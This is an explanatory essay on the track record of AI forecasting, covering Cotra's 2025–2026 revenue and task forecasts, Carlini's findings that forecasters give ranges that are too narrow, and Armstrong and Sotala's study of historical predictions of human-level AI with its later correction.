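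Cotra made the opposite errors in her forecasts for 2025, expecting slightly too much progress on most benchmarks and too little revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $17 billion in annualised revenue, but they reached about $30.5 billion. Respondents to the AI Digest survey as a whole underestimated revenue by about as much. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. LEAP's panel also underestimated how much work people would do with AI's help.

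Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 is $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July, so this forecast will probably be too low as well. Todd's median forecast for revenue at frontier companies is $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that it has had none. This is compatible with fast growth in AI revenue, which can multiply several times from a small base before it makes much difference to national output. AI Digest's respondents expected more public concern about AI than there was.

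Errors also vary between kinds of task. In January 2026 Cotra named an easier task in each of five areas, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |
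| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Designing games | Make a crude two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent story game: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100: far from done |

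Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December. It had managed three or four with more than four months left, and she estimates that progress was 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Maths was furthest ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

The dispute over the journal paper illustrates how AI can succeed at part of a job without being able to do all of it. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Software can't check a wedding in the same way. Cotra also notes that tasks which are easy to specify, as all of hers had to be, tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who judged progress on office work by these results would probably expect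 too much.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster whose central date is wrong can still be well calibrated if the range around it is wide enough. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to record their expectations because people easily forget what they used to think impossible. For many of the 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, readers were asked to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer.

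One forecasting question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) found that no possible answer fell inside more than half of the respondents' ranges. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong whatever the result, although their ranges were supposed to miss only a tenth of the time. Any respondent could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "0 to 100%".

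Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Some forecasts for programming had upper limits below the median human contestant, a level Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 had probably reached before they answered.

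AI Digest's respondents were much better calibrated on benchmarks than Carlini's, but they were forecasting only one year ahead, and the survey showed them recent scores. Ranges were also optional, and little more than a third of respondents gave them, perhaps the more careful ones. Their calibration was closer to that of Carlini's respondents on less familiar quantities. Only 73% of their 80% ranges for public concern contained the result, and the ranges for revenue did worse. People forecasting human-level AI have to predict further ahead than in either survey, and they have no series of past values to work from.

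### Predictions that were far too early

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates were commonly 50 years apart. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed when the paper appeared, and when they were made, their dates had been about as far ahead as those in the other predictions.

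The paper also became known for the mistaken claim that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. They took it to show whether the person making a prediction was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 36% were still 10 to 25 years ahead, though the share was 54% among researchers working on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers.

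The cleaned-up collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 predictions. Seven came from AI researchers before 2000, and their median date for human-level AI was 1988. Across the whole collection, the median prediction was 30 years ahead. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. So the field's first forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, and they were wrong by decades.

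These were public statements, though, and people with exciting views are more likely to make them. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people tended to give dates about a decade later. The early record may therefore show what outspoken researchers believed better than what most researchers did. (A popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives did badly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

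Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason to expect long-range forecasts to be poor. Experts become good at judgments when they make similar ones repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has neither the repetition nor the quick feedback. Benchmark forecasts now provide some of this practice, and Todd and Cotra both changed their methods after seeing their errors. But forecasters get this feedback on test scores a year or two ahead, and much less on whether AI that scores well can do whole occupations.

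Forecasters may also still favor dates about two decades away, as they have in the past. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task within 24 years. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date for AGI that was also 24 years away, assuming it comes this century. Either forecast could be right, but if the answer is always about 20 years, it contains no information about how close the technology is. The researcher surveys have varied more than that, since the wait was 37 years in 2022. The fall to 24 years is evidence that researchers were responding to events, and the 24-year figure itself is weaker evidence of when the machines will arrive.
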